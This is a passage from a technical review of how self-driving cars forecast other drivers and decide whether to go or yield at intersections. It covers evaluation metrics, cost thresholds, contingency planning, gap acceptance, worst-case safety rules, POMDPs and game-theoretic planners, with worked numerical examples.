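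Their explanation is that recorded road users cannot react. If a forecast leads the self-driving car to brake, the vehicle behind it brakes too, and the scene no longer matches the recording. When they measured forecast error inside the simulator, where other road users did react, it correlated strongly with driving performance. They estimated that this difference between recorded and simulated traffic accounted for 77 per cent of the mismatch with the simpler planner and 70 per cent with the other. However, part of the correlation may arise because a car that drives smoothly makes the vehicles around it easier to predict.

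When the sophisticated planner had to work in real time, it performed best with a formula that assumes constant speed and takes a millisecond to compute. The learned forecasters were more useful when the researchers gave the planner ten or thirty times as long.

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, used newer forecasters and 50 difficult scenes from the nuPlan driving records. One planner considered only each road user's most probable path, while the other kept several plans ready, each for different forecast paths. The table shows some of their results, with driving scores from 0 to 1.

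| Forecaster | minADE on its own datasets (m) | Score, single-path planner | Score, planner with several plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real future movements | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple motion formulas | 3.89 or 2.23 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

MTR-Mini has 86 per cent fewer parameters than MTR and ranked only fifth on displacement error, but the planner that kept several plans drove best with its forecasts. The simple formulas, one of which assumes constant speed, did as well as MTR with the single-path planner and much worse with the other. Accuracy therefore helped only up to a point, and only when the planner could use it. The differences among the learned models are less certain because there were only 50 scenes. The collision rate was 8 per cent with MTR and 2 per cent with MTR-Mini, a difference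 of three scenes.

Bouzidi and colleagues found that the single-path planner drove worse when forecasts jumped from one moment to the next, but Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between forecast consistency and driving performance. Bouzidi and colleagues replayed the recorded movements of other road users, so their test does not capture how those road users would react to the self-driving car, which Tran and colleagues considered most important.

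Improving forecasts won't help a planner much if it makes little use of them. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) tested planners that combine forecasting with planning, giving them the actual future movements of other road users. None drove significantly better than with its usual forecasts, although all drove worse with no forecasts.

Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* found a closer link between displacement error and driving performance. The researchers trained models of the same design with increasing amounts of computing power, then adapted each one to drive in a 30-second simulation. As the models grew, displacement errors fell, and so did the number of failures, which included collisions and making much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The researchers argue that earlier studies compared models that differed in many ways at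 once. Lower error may therefore indicate better driving when a team enlarges one model, yet be a poor guide for choosing between different designs. The Waymo models were planning the car's own path, however, so the result does not directly show that better forecasts of other drivers improve a separate planner.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also looked at scores for the self-driving car's own path. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, they collected published results for driving systems that researchers had tested both on recordings and in an interactive simulator. For seven systems, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, but the figures in their table give about −0.14. With seven systems, a correlation must be about 0.79 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the test could not have detected a moderate link.

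A score from the NAVSIM benchmark did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It combines avoiding collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress along the route. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83. Avoiding collisions had a correlation of 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored 97.8 per cent or more on it. SafeDrive, the system with the best safety scores, came fifth in the simulator, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its penalties for driving too slowly. Whether a forecast counts as improving driving therefore depends on how heavily the test weighs delay against danger.

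All these studies scored predicted paths. None tested whether a lower Brier score or a higher AUC for stop forecasts improved a car's decisions at intersections, and the evidence against displacement error is a reason to test that.

### Scores that take the planner into account

Several researchers have proposed scores that count an error only as far as it would affect the car's plan. Tran and colleagues describe an early one, planning KL divergence, which its inventors designed for object detection. The planner assigns probabilities to its own possible actions twice, once from the true scene and once from what the software detected. The score measures how far apart the two sets are:

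divergence = sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is an action's probability given the true scene and *q* its probability given the software's version of the scene. The same divergence can score forecasts. Suppose a planner given the other driver's real movement would assign 90 per cent to waiting and 10 per cent to going. If the forecast changes these to 60 and 40, the divergence is 0.23. If it changes them to 10 and 90, the divergence is 1.76. An error about a car that has already passed would leave the plan unchanged and score zero. Another measure, the control-aware prediction objective (CAPO), gives more weight to errors about the road users who cause the self-driving car to react most.

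*Measuring What Matters* (2025) also found that conventional error scores do not reflect how well a planner drives with the forecasts. It proposes a replacement score, ED-Eva, which weights accuracy and a wide spread of possible paths differently depending on the traffic situation. In tests with several forecasters and planners, ED-Eva tracked driving performance better than the usual scores. This approach suits stop forecasting, where a model that covers both stopping and going may be more useful than one whose single best path is slightly closer to what the driver did.

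Instead of a combined score, *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports collision rates and displacement error separately at every half-second up to six seconds, so that engineers can see when a forecast starts to go wrong. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) isolates the learned pairing between the self-driving car's possible futures and those of the surrounding traffic by removing it and leaving each road user's own forecast and the planner unchanged.

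Tran and colleagues object that planning KL divergence and CAPO still rely on recordings, in which other drivers never respond to the self-driving car. Drivers in a simulator can respond, but they follow a model of human behaviour that may be inaccurate. If the simulated drivers yield too readily, a forecaster that predicts too many stops will score well in simulation and badly on the road.

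## Deciding to go or to yield from an uncertain forecast

A planner has to choose an action based on the probability that the other driver will stop. In case B, turning risks a crash if the oncoming driver doesn't stop, while waiting delays the car somewhat whatever the driver does.

### A rule for one decision

Let *p* be the stop probability and *q* the chance that a failure to stop ends in a crash. *q* can be below 1 because either vehicle may still brake or swerve. Let *C* be the cost of a crash and *W* the cost of waiting, in the same units. Going has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*qC*, so the car should go only if

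(1 − *p*)*qC* < *W*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *W*/(*qC*)

If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as waiting and *q* is 0.5, then *qC* is 5,000*W* and *p* must exceed 1 − 1/5,000, or 0.9998. The table shows how the threshold changes with *C* and *W*.

| Cost of a crash | Chance that a failure to stop ends in a crash | *p* must exceed | Failures to stop at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000*W* | 0.5 | 0.998 | 1 in 500 |
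| 10,000*W* | 0.1 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000*W* | 0.5 | 0.9998 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10,000*W* | 1 | 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000*W* | 0.5 | 0.999998 | 1 in 500,000 |

A model can rank drivers well and still hardly ever justify a forecast above 0.9998. Suppose that 45 per cent of drivers stop, as in the Michigan turns, and that the model's scores for stoppers and non-stoppers follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.90, which the Michigan model reached 25 metres from the centre, only about one stopper in 21,000 would score high enough to justify such a forecast. With an AUC of 0.99, about one in six would. A model with an AUC of 0.90 that often gives forecasts this high is therefore probably overconfident. By the rule of three, checking such forecasts would take about 15,000 of them in which every driver stopped.

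A high base rate of yielding can make the threshold much easier to reach. In case A, most drivers turning left yield when a car is close. If only one in 1,000 turned anyway, the same model with an AUC of 0.90 could justify a forecast above 0.9998 for about half of the drivers who wait. In case B, few oncoming drivers stop, so the forecast stays below the threshold for almost all of them, and the decision to turn usually depends on the size of the gap.

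Choosing values for *C* and *W* is harder than doing the arithmetic. If waiting takes ten seconds, setting *C* at 10,000*W* makes a crash as bad as 100,000 seconds of delay, or about 28 hours. That might be fair for a dented bumper, but few people would accept it for a broken neck. A car that goes exactly at the threshold also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing each time. A taxi that did this ten times a day would crash about once every three years, and a fleet of 1,000 such taxis would crash about once a day.

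People also disagree about whose costs to count. The passenger saves the ten seconds, while the oncoming driver bears part of the risk. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, call the trade-off between safety, comfort and efficiency "inherently subjective". Some planners assign no cost to a crash and instead limit its probability to a tolerance that the engineers choose. For a single decision this changes little, because the cost rule already limits the crash probability, (1 − *p*)*q*, to *W*/*C*. People then disagree about the tolerance instead of the cost of a crash.

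Commercial interests affect that choice. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) models a taxi network that treats every left turn as risky and limits the number on each route. A tight limit rules out so many routes that the service loses a good deal of demand and profit. An operator that sets the limit alone therefore weighs its own profit against injuries to other people. The paper suggests that operators could adjust the limit to balance safety against profit, and that cities could use such experiments to set guidelines on acceptable risk.

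### A different cut-off at each distance

A wrong forecast does less harm when the other driver is far away, because the self-driving car still has time to correct it. Tan and colleagues therefore proposed in 2015 that the cut-off for relying on a stop should vary along the approach. The cost rule gives the same result if *q* rises as the driver gets closer. With *C* at 10,000*W* and invented but plausible values of *q*, the cut-offs would be:

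| Other driver's distance from the centre | Chance that a wrong forecast ends in a crash | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 95 m | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| 50 m | 0.05 | 0.998 |
| 25 m | 0.5 | 0.9998 |

The Michigan researchers suggested finding the cut-offs from the capture ratio and the false positive ratio. At each metre, engineers would attach a cost to each kind of error and search numerically for the cut-off with the lowest total. If a share *s* of drivers will stop, the cost per driver is

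*s*(1 − capture ratio)*W* + (1 − *s*)(false positive ratio)*qC*

The Michigan data set is too small for this search. With *s* at 0.45 and *qC* at 5,000*W*, never relying on a stop gives an expected loss of 0.45*W* per driver. Even a model that captured every stop would need a false positive ratio below 0.016 per cent to do better. Only 1,011 of the left turns had no stop, so a single false positive makes the ratio 0.1 per cent. The search would pick a cut-off that no non-stopper in the sample passed, but the next non-stopper might pass it. Tan and colleagues plotted cut-offs only up to 90 per cent, well below the range that matters here.

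The right cut-off also depends on the self-driving car's own distance and speed. If the other driver is 25 metres from the centre but the self-driving car is 10 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 15 metres per second, the self-driving car will reach that point in under a second, and a wrong forecast will probably do no harm. A full set of cut-offs would need an entry for every combination of both vehicles' distances and speeds, so planners usually calculate where both vehicles would be if the forecast turned out wrong instead.

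### How much time a good forecast leaves

Forecasts improve as the other driver gets closer, but the self-driving car has fewer options left. At 10 metres per second, a driver 25 metres from the centre of the intersection is 2.5 seconds away.

In case B, that is too late to start a turn. From its own stop line, the self-driving car may have to travel about 15 metres before its rear leaves the oncoming lane, which takes 3.9 seconds from a standstill at 2 metres per second squared. If the car has already pulled forward to the edge of the oncoming lane, it has only 8.8 metres to cover, assuming a lane 3.8 metres wide and a car 5 metres long. That takes 2.5 seconds at 2.87 metres per second squared, the strongest acceleration that *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* allows for, so the car would leave the lane just as the other vehicle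 arrived.

In case A, a gentle stop from 15 metres per second takes 45 metres, including half a second to respond. If the self-driving car and the human driver are both 2.5 seconds from the crossing point, the self-driving car has only 37.5 metres to stop and must brake at 3.75 metres per second squared. It can do this, but its passengers will notice the harder braking.

### Keeping a way to stop

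The cost rule describes a single, final decision, but a car approaching an intersection rarely has to make one. It can drive the next few tenths of a second in a way that suits either outcome, then update its forecast. As long as a stopping path remains, a wrong forecast leads to braking instead of a crash, so *q* is close to zero and even a poor forecast is enough to continue. The threshold of 0.9998 applies only when the car is about to lose its last stopping path.

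Engineers call this contingency planning. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proactive version, in which the planner calculates several paths that share the same first stretch and then branch. At an intersection, one branch goes through if the other driver yields, and another stops if the driver turns. The planner waits until the branching time to choose between them. A reactive planner follows its normal path and switches to a fallback only when it detects the turn, which may then require a violent maneuver.

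Zheng and colleagues would keep both branches open, whatever the probabilities, until the other driver's behaviour is settled. They suggest 0.95 as an illustrative threshold at which software might treat the behaviour as settled, provided the forecasts are calibrated. Under the costs used above, a 5 per cent chance of being wrong has an expected cost of 250*W* if no stopping path remains. A threshold of 0.95 is therefore reasonable for changing the plan while the car can still stop, but far too low for giving up the ability to stop.

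In case A, the self-driving car is 75 metres from the area where the paths cross, travelling at 15 metres per second, so it would arrive in five seconds. An oncoming driver who wants to turn left is 25 metres from her stop line, travelling at 10 metres per second. She is braking at 2 metres per second squared, just hard enough to stop at the line.

For the first two seconds, a driver who will wait and one who will turn without waiting behave the same way. Then the one who will wait keeps braking, while the other holds 6 metres per second, crosses the line at 3.5 seconds and reaches the crossing area, 9 metres further on, at 5 seconds, at the same time as the self-driving car.

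The self-driving car cannot tell these drivers apart at first, so it slows at 1 metre per second squared for two seconds and then holds 13 metres per second. In the table, a gentle stop means braking at 3 metres per second squared and a firm stop means braking at 5, each after a half-second response time.

| Time | Self-driving car's speed and distance left | Required deceleration, driver who will wait (m/s²) | Required deceleration, driver who will turn (m/s²) | Stop still open to the self-driving car |
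|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15 m/s, 75 m | 2.0 | 2.0 | Gentle |
| 2.0 s | 13 m/s, 47 m | 2.0 | 2.0 | Gentle |
| 2.5 s | 13 m/s, 40.5 m | 2.0 | 3.0 | Gentle |
| 2.9 s | 13 m/s, 35.3 m | 2.0 | 5.0 | Gentle, last chance |
| 3.8 s | 13 m/s, 23.6 m | 2.0 | Already over the line | Firm, last chance |

By 2.9 seconds, a driver who has stopped braking would need to brake at 5 metres per second squared to stop, so a stop is very unlikely. The self-driving car can still stop gently. If it had stayed at 15 metres per second, it would have had to start braking by 2 seconds to stop gently, when the two drivers still looked the same. Starting to brake at 2.9 seconds would have required 4.7 metres per second squared.

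If the driver keeps braking, the self-driving car can wait until the 3.8-second mark before giving up the option of a firm stop. She is then moving at 2.4 metres per second, 1.4 metres from her line. If she changed her mind and accelerated at 2 metres per second squared, she would reach the crossing area at about 6.05 seconds. The self-driving car, having sped up again, would have left it at about 5.9 seconds. If she accelerated at 2.87 metres per second squared, she would arrive at 5.8 seconds, and the two cars could touch. Some risk remains when the self-driving car commits to going, but a collision would now require a nearly stationary driver to pull out hard in front of an approaching car. Slowing early has delayed the passengers by less than half a second.

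Evidence from tests supports slowing early. The Michigan assessment of Autoware.Universe, the open-source driving software, simulated 99 versions of case A three times each, with the other vehicle turning left in front of the car. In every version the car could have avoided a crash by braking or accelerating within physical limits, but the software crashed in 55.6 per cent of the runs. In a separate simulation of whole journeys, when the software had right of way, it responded to an aggressive driver only once that driver had entered its path. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a single simulated scene of case A in which a car that did not slow for the intersection hit the left-turning vehicle, while two others slowed early, let it turn first and did not crash. However, a car that lets every left-turning driver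 go first gives up its priority at every junction.

**When to branch.** A planner that branches too early commits before it knows enough, and one that branches too late slows the car because the shared stretch of its plan has to suit both outcomes for longer. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) reports both failures in simulations with one branching time, and proposes using several so that the planner can resolve its uncertainty about one driver before another. On a simulated highway with four other vehicles, each with two possible intentions (16 combinations in all), a planner with one branching time failed to finish overtaking, and one with four finished safely. But half of the calculations took longer than 2.14 seconds, during which a car at 13 metres per second covers 28 metres. At that speed of calculation, the self-driving car in the timeline above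 would have received hardly more than one new plan before its last chance to stop gently. A planner that needs to respond to a braking driver has to finish several plans a second.

*CoPlanner* (2025) combines branching with a learned trajectory forecaster. It samples several short-term segments, generates several longer futures for each, and chooses a path for the self-driving car that does well on average across those futures. If none of the sampled futures includes the other driver failing to stop, that possibility has no effect on the choice.

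Nyberg and colleagues add a safety guarantee. Their planner follows a plan based on the most likely movements of visible traffic only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step. The fallback must avoid every place that other road users could reach, including road users hidden from view. For example, when the self-driving car is waiting to turn left, a van waiting to turn left from the opposite direction may hide an oncoming car. The method assumes that the sensors correctly detect everything in their line of sight, and the researchers tested it only in simulation.

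A planner can also produce this behaviour without separate branches. *Unifying Decision-Making and Trajectory-Planning in Unsignalized Intersections Using Time-Varying Potential Fields* (Costa, Cerrito and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the car's path that grows as other vehicles get closer to occupying the junction. The planner repeats a single calculation every cycle to determine whether the car crosses, slows or stops. It accounts for drivers who should yield but might not, but ignores vehicles already stopped at their line. If a stopped vehicle sets off, the planner detects this only once the vehicle is moving, so it must re-plan quickly.

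### Gap acceptance

In case B, the self-driving car can often plan without a stop forecast. It assumes that the oncoming vehicle will keep coming and turns only if the gap is long enough. Traffic engineers have measured for decades which gaps human drivers accept. Their main measure is the critical gap, roughly the shortest gap that a typical driver will take. They also use critical headway, which is measured from the front of one oncoming vehicle to the front of the next.

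For left turns at signals without a green arrow, the Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American reference, uses a critical headway of 4.5 seconds, plus 2.5 seconds for each following car that turns in the same gap. Ryus (2020) reported in *Gap Acceptance parameters (critical and follow-up headway)*, a reply on the manual's forum, that these values had been in the signals chapter since 1985 and that the chapter's author believed they came from a 1977 study. For left turns off a major road where only the side road has stop signs, a National Academies report recommends a critical gap of 4.1 seconds, and more for heavy vehicles. The manual's method for these junctions has changed little since 2010, according to PTV Group's *Two-way stop nodes*, a guide to traffic-modelling software.

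Road designers use longer gaps because cautious drivers and slow vehicles need enough time too. TxDOT's *Case F-Left turns from the major road*, from the Texas transportation department's design manual, sets the gap at 5.5 seconds for a stopped passenger car, 6.5 for a single-unit truck and 7.5 for a combination truck. Designers use these gaps to calculate how far a waiting driver must be able to see. For a left turn from a stop on the minor road, where the driver must cross one stream of traffic and join another, TxDOT's *Case B-Intersections with stop control on the minor road* sets the gap at 7.5 seconds for a car, plus half a second for each extra lane.

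A self-driving car that needs 3.9 seconds to clear the lane has a margin of only 0.6 seconds when it turns into a 4.5-second gap. If an oncoming driver at 15 metres per second accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks to 3.8 seconds and the oncoming vehicle arrives before the turn ends. A 5.5-second gap would shrink to 4.5 seconds, leaving a margin of just over half a second. Few drivers would speed up that much, and a human turning into a 4.5-second gap can usually count on the oncoming driver to ease off. Software that accepts the same gap because humans do also relies on the oncoming driver to cooperate.

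Requiring a large gap does not guarantee safety. In the Michigan assessment's version of case B, Autoware.Universe was ultra-conservative before the turn in about two thirds of the runs, by the researchers' measures, yet it crashed in 2.6 per cent of them. Waiting longer does not help if the software misjudges when the oncoming vehicle will arrive.

### Worst-case rules

A self-driving car can also avoid relying on a forecast by assuming that the other driver will do the worst thing within stated limits, and driving so that no crash follows. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at Mobileye, which sells driving systems, proposed the best-known version, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The model is based on the legal duty to take reasonable care and has five common-sense rules, including "Right-of-way is given, not taken"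 and a duty to avoid a crash wherever the car can do so without causing another.

The simplest part of the model gives the distance a car must keep from the one in front:

safe distance = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* the front car's. In the worst case, the front car brakes at *B* while the rear car accelerates at *a* for its response time ρ and then brakes at *b*. If both cars travel at 15 metres per second, ρ is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 25.7 metres. If the distance falls below this, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder after its response time.

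Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always responds this way will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than *B* and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reproduced the result for movement along the lane using software that checks proofs. A front car that brakes harder than *B* can still cause a crash.

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) describes how to use the model where lanes cross, by finding the point where the other lane meets the car's own and applying the distances and responses there. For case A, a similar check would calculate whether the left-turning driver could still stop if she behaved as badly as the limits allow. Suppose she might accelerate at 1 metre per second squared for one second, then brake at 5. At the start of the timeline above,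 she passes, because she would need to brake at only 4.2 to stop. One second later she would need 5.4 and fails, although she is halfway through an ordinary, gentle stop. The self-driving car would then have to brake hard for a driver who was going to wait. If the assumed delay before she brakes is half a second, she passes until shortly before the three-second mark. The result depends heavily on this delay, which nobody can determine by observing her car.

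Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that these numbers trade soundness against usefulness, and argue that regulators should set them. Standard 2846 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), published in April 2022, covers part of the question by listing the minimum assumptions that developers must consider about what other road users might reasonably do. In slides on the draft, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. Under the draft, developers should assume that other road users at intersections may violate or give up their right of way. Developers should also assume limits on how hard those users brake, how quickly they change direction and how long they take to respond.

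The draft's assumptions are symbols without values. The slides cite two numbers already in regulation. A United Nations rule for automated lane keeping counts any braking demand above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German rule lets developers assume that a vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Neither rule specifies how hard a driver turning left will brake. IEEE published a guide to choosing values in 2024, and IEEE (2022), the standard's catalogue entry, lists the standard as active, with a 2025 amendment. According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, the standard does not cover errors of prediction and perception, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A company could therefore follow the standard and still have a poor stop forecaster.

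### Can a car that assumes the worst ever turn?

The usual objection to worst-case rules is that they would stop a car from ever turning left on a busy road. Damm and colleagues argue that cars planned this way would perform too poorly for their owners to accept. The time lost grows much faster than the required gap. Suppose that oncoming vehicles arrive at random, one every three seconds on average, with no signal to interrupt them. A standard formula for random arrivals gives the average wait for a gap:

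| Gap the car requires | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 4.5 s | 6 s |
| 5.5 s | 10 s |
| 8 s | 32 s |
| 12 s | 149 s |

A self-driving car that allowed for an oncoming driver accelerating hard, and for another driver hidden behind him, might have to wait for a longer gap in traffic. It would then hold up everyone behind it for minutes, and some of them would take risks to get past.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise the same objection to extreme worst cases. If a planner assumed that the car in front could brake infinitely hard, it would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as a wall. On a highway, no action can protect a car in the middle lane from every neighbour who might swerve into it, so a car that insisted on absolute safety could not drive there. They therefore plan only for reasonable behaviour. Nyberg and colleagues similarly assume that hidden road users do only what the traffic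 rules allow.

This makes turning possible, but the limits exclude some things that drivers really do. Speeding up through a red light breaks the traffic rules, but drivers did it at a measurable rate at the Virginia intersections, and a measurable rate is part of IEEE's own definition of foreseeable. Unlike the cost rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is meant to ensure that the self-driving car never causes a crash, so a crash that another driver causes does not count as a failure of the model. The person in the other car is hurt either way, so a planner also needs a forecast of how often drivers break the assumptions.

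A more practical approach is to consider the worst case only in a separate safety check. An ordinary planner uses forecasts to choose an efficient path, and the check intervenes only if that path would leave the car without a safe fallback. Nyberg and colleagues warn that this works badly if the planner ignores the check, because the car then approaches the limit without slowing and has to brake sharply. Their planner accounts for the fallback from the start, so the car slows a little beforehand.

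The remaining option is to reduce the uncertainty, for instance by edging forward and watching how the oncoming driver responds. Mustafa and colleagues compared their planner, which does this, with several others in a simulated scenario. One of the others waited for the oncoming vehicle to pass when it could have gone, and another ended in deadlock. Mustafa and colleagues' planner had no collisions in 20 runs and deadlocked in one. With only 20 runs, a true collision rate of up to 15 per cent is still consistent with that result.

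## Planning when the other driver reacts to the car

Edging forward at an intersection helps a self-driving car only because the oncoming driver may respond to it. The cost rule for going or yielding ignores that response, because it treats the probability that the driver will stop as fixed, whatever the car does.

In case B, the self-driving car wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver. Suppose, using invented figures, that 4 per cent of oncoming drivers stop if the car stays behind its line and 30 per cent stop if it has pulled forward. If one in five of the left-turning cars in the training data had pulled forward, a model that did not account for the car's position would forecast a stop probability of about 9 per cent. That is too high for a car behind the line and far too low for one that has pulled forward.

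Slowing down can also cause the other driver to go. In case A, the self-driving car is going straight and a human driver may turn left in front of it. The planner in the earlier timeline slowed the car from 15 to 13 metres per second to keep a gentle stop available. After two seconds of slowing, the car is 3.6 seconds from the crossing area, instead of 3.0 if it had kept its speed. A driver who would have refused the shorter gap might accept the longer one, or think the car is letting her go first.

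*Dynamic Inference* (2021) describes the same difficulty when a car cuts into a lane. If the software forecasts that the driver behind will not yield, the planner can widen the gap and still try to cut in, or slow down and aim for the space behind that driver. Either choice changes the gap that the software uses to make its next forecast.

### The frozen robot problem

A planner that ignores its own influence on other drivers may classify every way forward as unsafe, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem. Trautman and Krause described it in 2010 for robots moving through crowds, which stop or make needless detours when their surroundings become complex enough. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that this definition is too narrow because robots perform badly in crowds well before they stop completely. It counts a self-driving car creeping across an intersection as a milder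 case of the same failure.

Most current driving software is vulnerable to the problem because it forecasts what others will do and then plans around that forecast. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* calls this arrangement "human leader" and describes it as prone to excessive caution.

More accurate forecasts of each driver would not be enough to keep the car from freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) says that one cause of freezing is forecasts so broad that together they block every path. It also reports an argument that a robot that knew everybody's exact path would still freeze if it had no model of cooperation. On a busy street, a perfect forecast of what oncoming drivers will do while the car waits at its line may show no usable gap, because a gap opens only when a driver makes room. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* concludes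 that a robot can avoid freezing by anticipating that people will cooperate with it.

Even a few drivers willing to stop can greatly shorten a cautious car's wait. If one driver in twenty would stop in the random traffic from the earlier waiting-time calculation, and the car could recognise this at once, the average wait for a car that requires a 12-second gap would fall from 149 seconds to about 40. For a car that requires an eight-second gap, it would fall from 32 seconds to 19.

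### Planning over hidden intentions

One remedy is to treat the other driver's intention as a hidden state that the car can learn about from observations, and to model the planning problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP specifies the possible hidden states, the actions open to the car, how each action may change the state, what the sensors would probably show in each state, and the rewards for progress and safety. The software keeps a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every observation. It chooses an action by considering what it might observe next and how it could then respond.

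For example, an oncoming driver in case B is either yielding or not, and the car's initial belief that he is yielding is 10 per cent. Suppose that a yielding driver begins to brake in a given half-second 60 per cent of the time, and that a driver who is not yielding does so 5 per cent of the time, perhaps for a bump. If the driver begins to brake, Bayes' rule gives

chance of yielding = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.57

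If he does not brake, the belief falls to 4.5 per cent.

A second half-second of braking adds less evidence than the first, because a driver who is already braking tends to continue, whatever the reason. If the software applied the same two percentages again, the estimated probability that the driver is yielding would jump to 94 per cent. If 95 per cent of yielding drivers and 60 per cent of the others continue braking, it rises only to 68 per cent. Software that made the first calculation would pass a threshold of 0.9998 after two and a half seconds of braking. With the more realistic percentages, it would need about nine and a half seconds, by which time the driver would have stopped or reached the intersection. A usable model therefore also needs the driver's speed and distance, which show whether he can still stop.

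The car's own action can change the hidden state, the other driver's intention to yield or not. Suppose that one in five of the drivers who were not going to yield change their minds when the car pulls forward. Pulling forward then raises the car's belief that the driver will yield from 10 to 28 per cent before anybody brakes. The first half-second of braking raises it to 82 per cent, compared with 57 per cent if the car had waited. The planner can compare waiting with pulling forward by how each would affect the driver's intention and how much the car would learn about it.

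*Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Tiwari, Vazhaeparampil and Preston, 2025) tests this kind of planning for a system that would advise human drivers. Its 60 simulated four-way intersections included sensor noise, hidden vehicles and drivers who ran stop signs. A planner with fixed right-of-way rules avoided collisions in 37 of the 60 runs. Two planners that estimated the probabilities of things they couldn't observe each avoided collisions in 56. A third, which also samples many possible futures before each decision, did best, but the paper gives its collision-free rate as both 97.5 and 98.9 per cent, and neither figure is possible with 60 runs. The planners had to estimate the vehicles' order of arrival and whether pedestrians were present, but not anyone's willingness to yield. The test therefore supports keeping track of uncertainty,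 but provides little evidence about influencing other drivers.

A POMDP works well only if its assumptions about how drivers in each hidden state behave are accurate. Exact solutions take too long to compute, so planners approximate them. Mustafa and colleagues object that methods of this kind usually rely on simple driver models that miss much of what people do.

### Treating the encounter as a game

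Game theory instead assumes the other driver is also choosing the best response to the car. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. The table gives illustrative costs for two vehicles whose paths cross.

| | Other driver goes | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | 100 for each | 0 for the car, 5 for the other driver |
| Car waits | 5 for the car, 0 for the other driver | 10 for each |

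There are two such equilibria: the car goes and the driver waits, or the driver goes and the car waits. A common way to find one is iterated best response, in which the software repeatedly works out each side's best reply to the other. The starting forecast can determine which equilibrium it finds. If the other driver has a 9 per cent chance of going, the car's expected cost is 9 if it goes and 9.55 if it waits, so it goes. The driver's best reply is to wait, and the calculation settles there. At 10 per cent, waiting has the lower expected cost, and the calculation settles on the car waiting and the driver going. The method therefore turns a small chance that the driver will go into either zero or a certainty, which is justified only if he reasons in the same way.

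*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) softens this effect. Its planner starts with five forecast paths for each surrounding vehicle and 128 candidate paths for the self-driving car. Over ten rounds, it gives more weight to each vehicle's paths that avoid the other vehicles, make progress and are comfortable. It also checks whether the reweighted forecasts match a driver's actual movements better than the original forecasts. If they do not, the planner changes the weights less and drives more cautiously.

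In 30 simulated lane changes in traffic, the game-theoretic planner scored 70.0 out of 100, while a planner that chose from the same candidate paths but assumed other vehicles would hold their speed scored 63.4. On two broader sets of ordinary driving, the game-theoretic planner scored slightly lower, with 87.4 against 88.5 on one and 86.5 against 89.5 on the other. In a separate test, the first round of reweighting raised the progress score from 47 to 87 and lowered the score for avoiding collisions from 99.3 to 98.0. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this jump in progress to the update rule, which makes the first change large, and to the starting point, where all candidate paths have equal weight and the planner happens to select a slow, safe one. The jump therefore does not measure how much the planner gains by accounting for other people's reactions.

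Right of way can determine which equilibrium applies. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (Shu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives each road user a number from −1 to 1. A pedestrian on a crossing gets 1, a vehicle facing a red light gets −1, and vehicles with weaker claims to priority get values near zero. The number changes the costs in the game so that road users with priority behave more assertively. At a simulated junction with yield signs, the car went first when it had priority, whereas an earlier version without the rules gave way. A full-size shuttle bus using the method also stopped at a stop sign and then crossed. Each demonstration covered a single scene, so they do not show how often the method would fail.

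Other game models assign roles to the players. In *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025), a follower prepares for the worst the other player might do, which amounts to yielding, while a leader assumes that the other player is a follower and goes ahead. Both players may act as leaders and risk a collision, or both may act as followers and wait.

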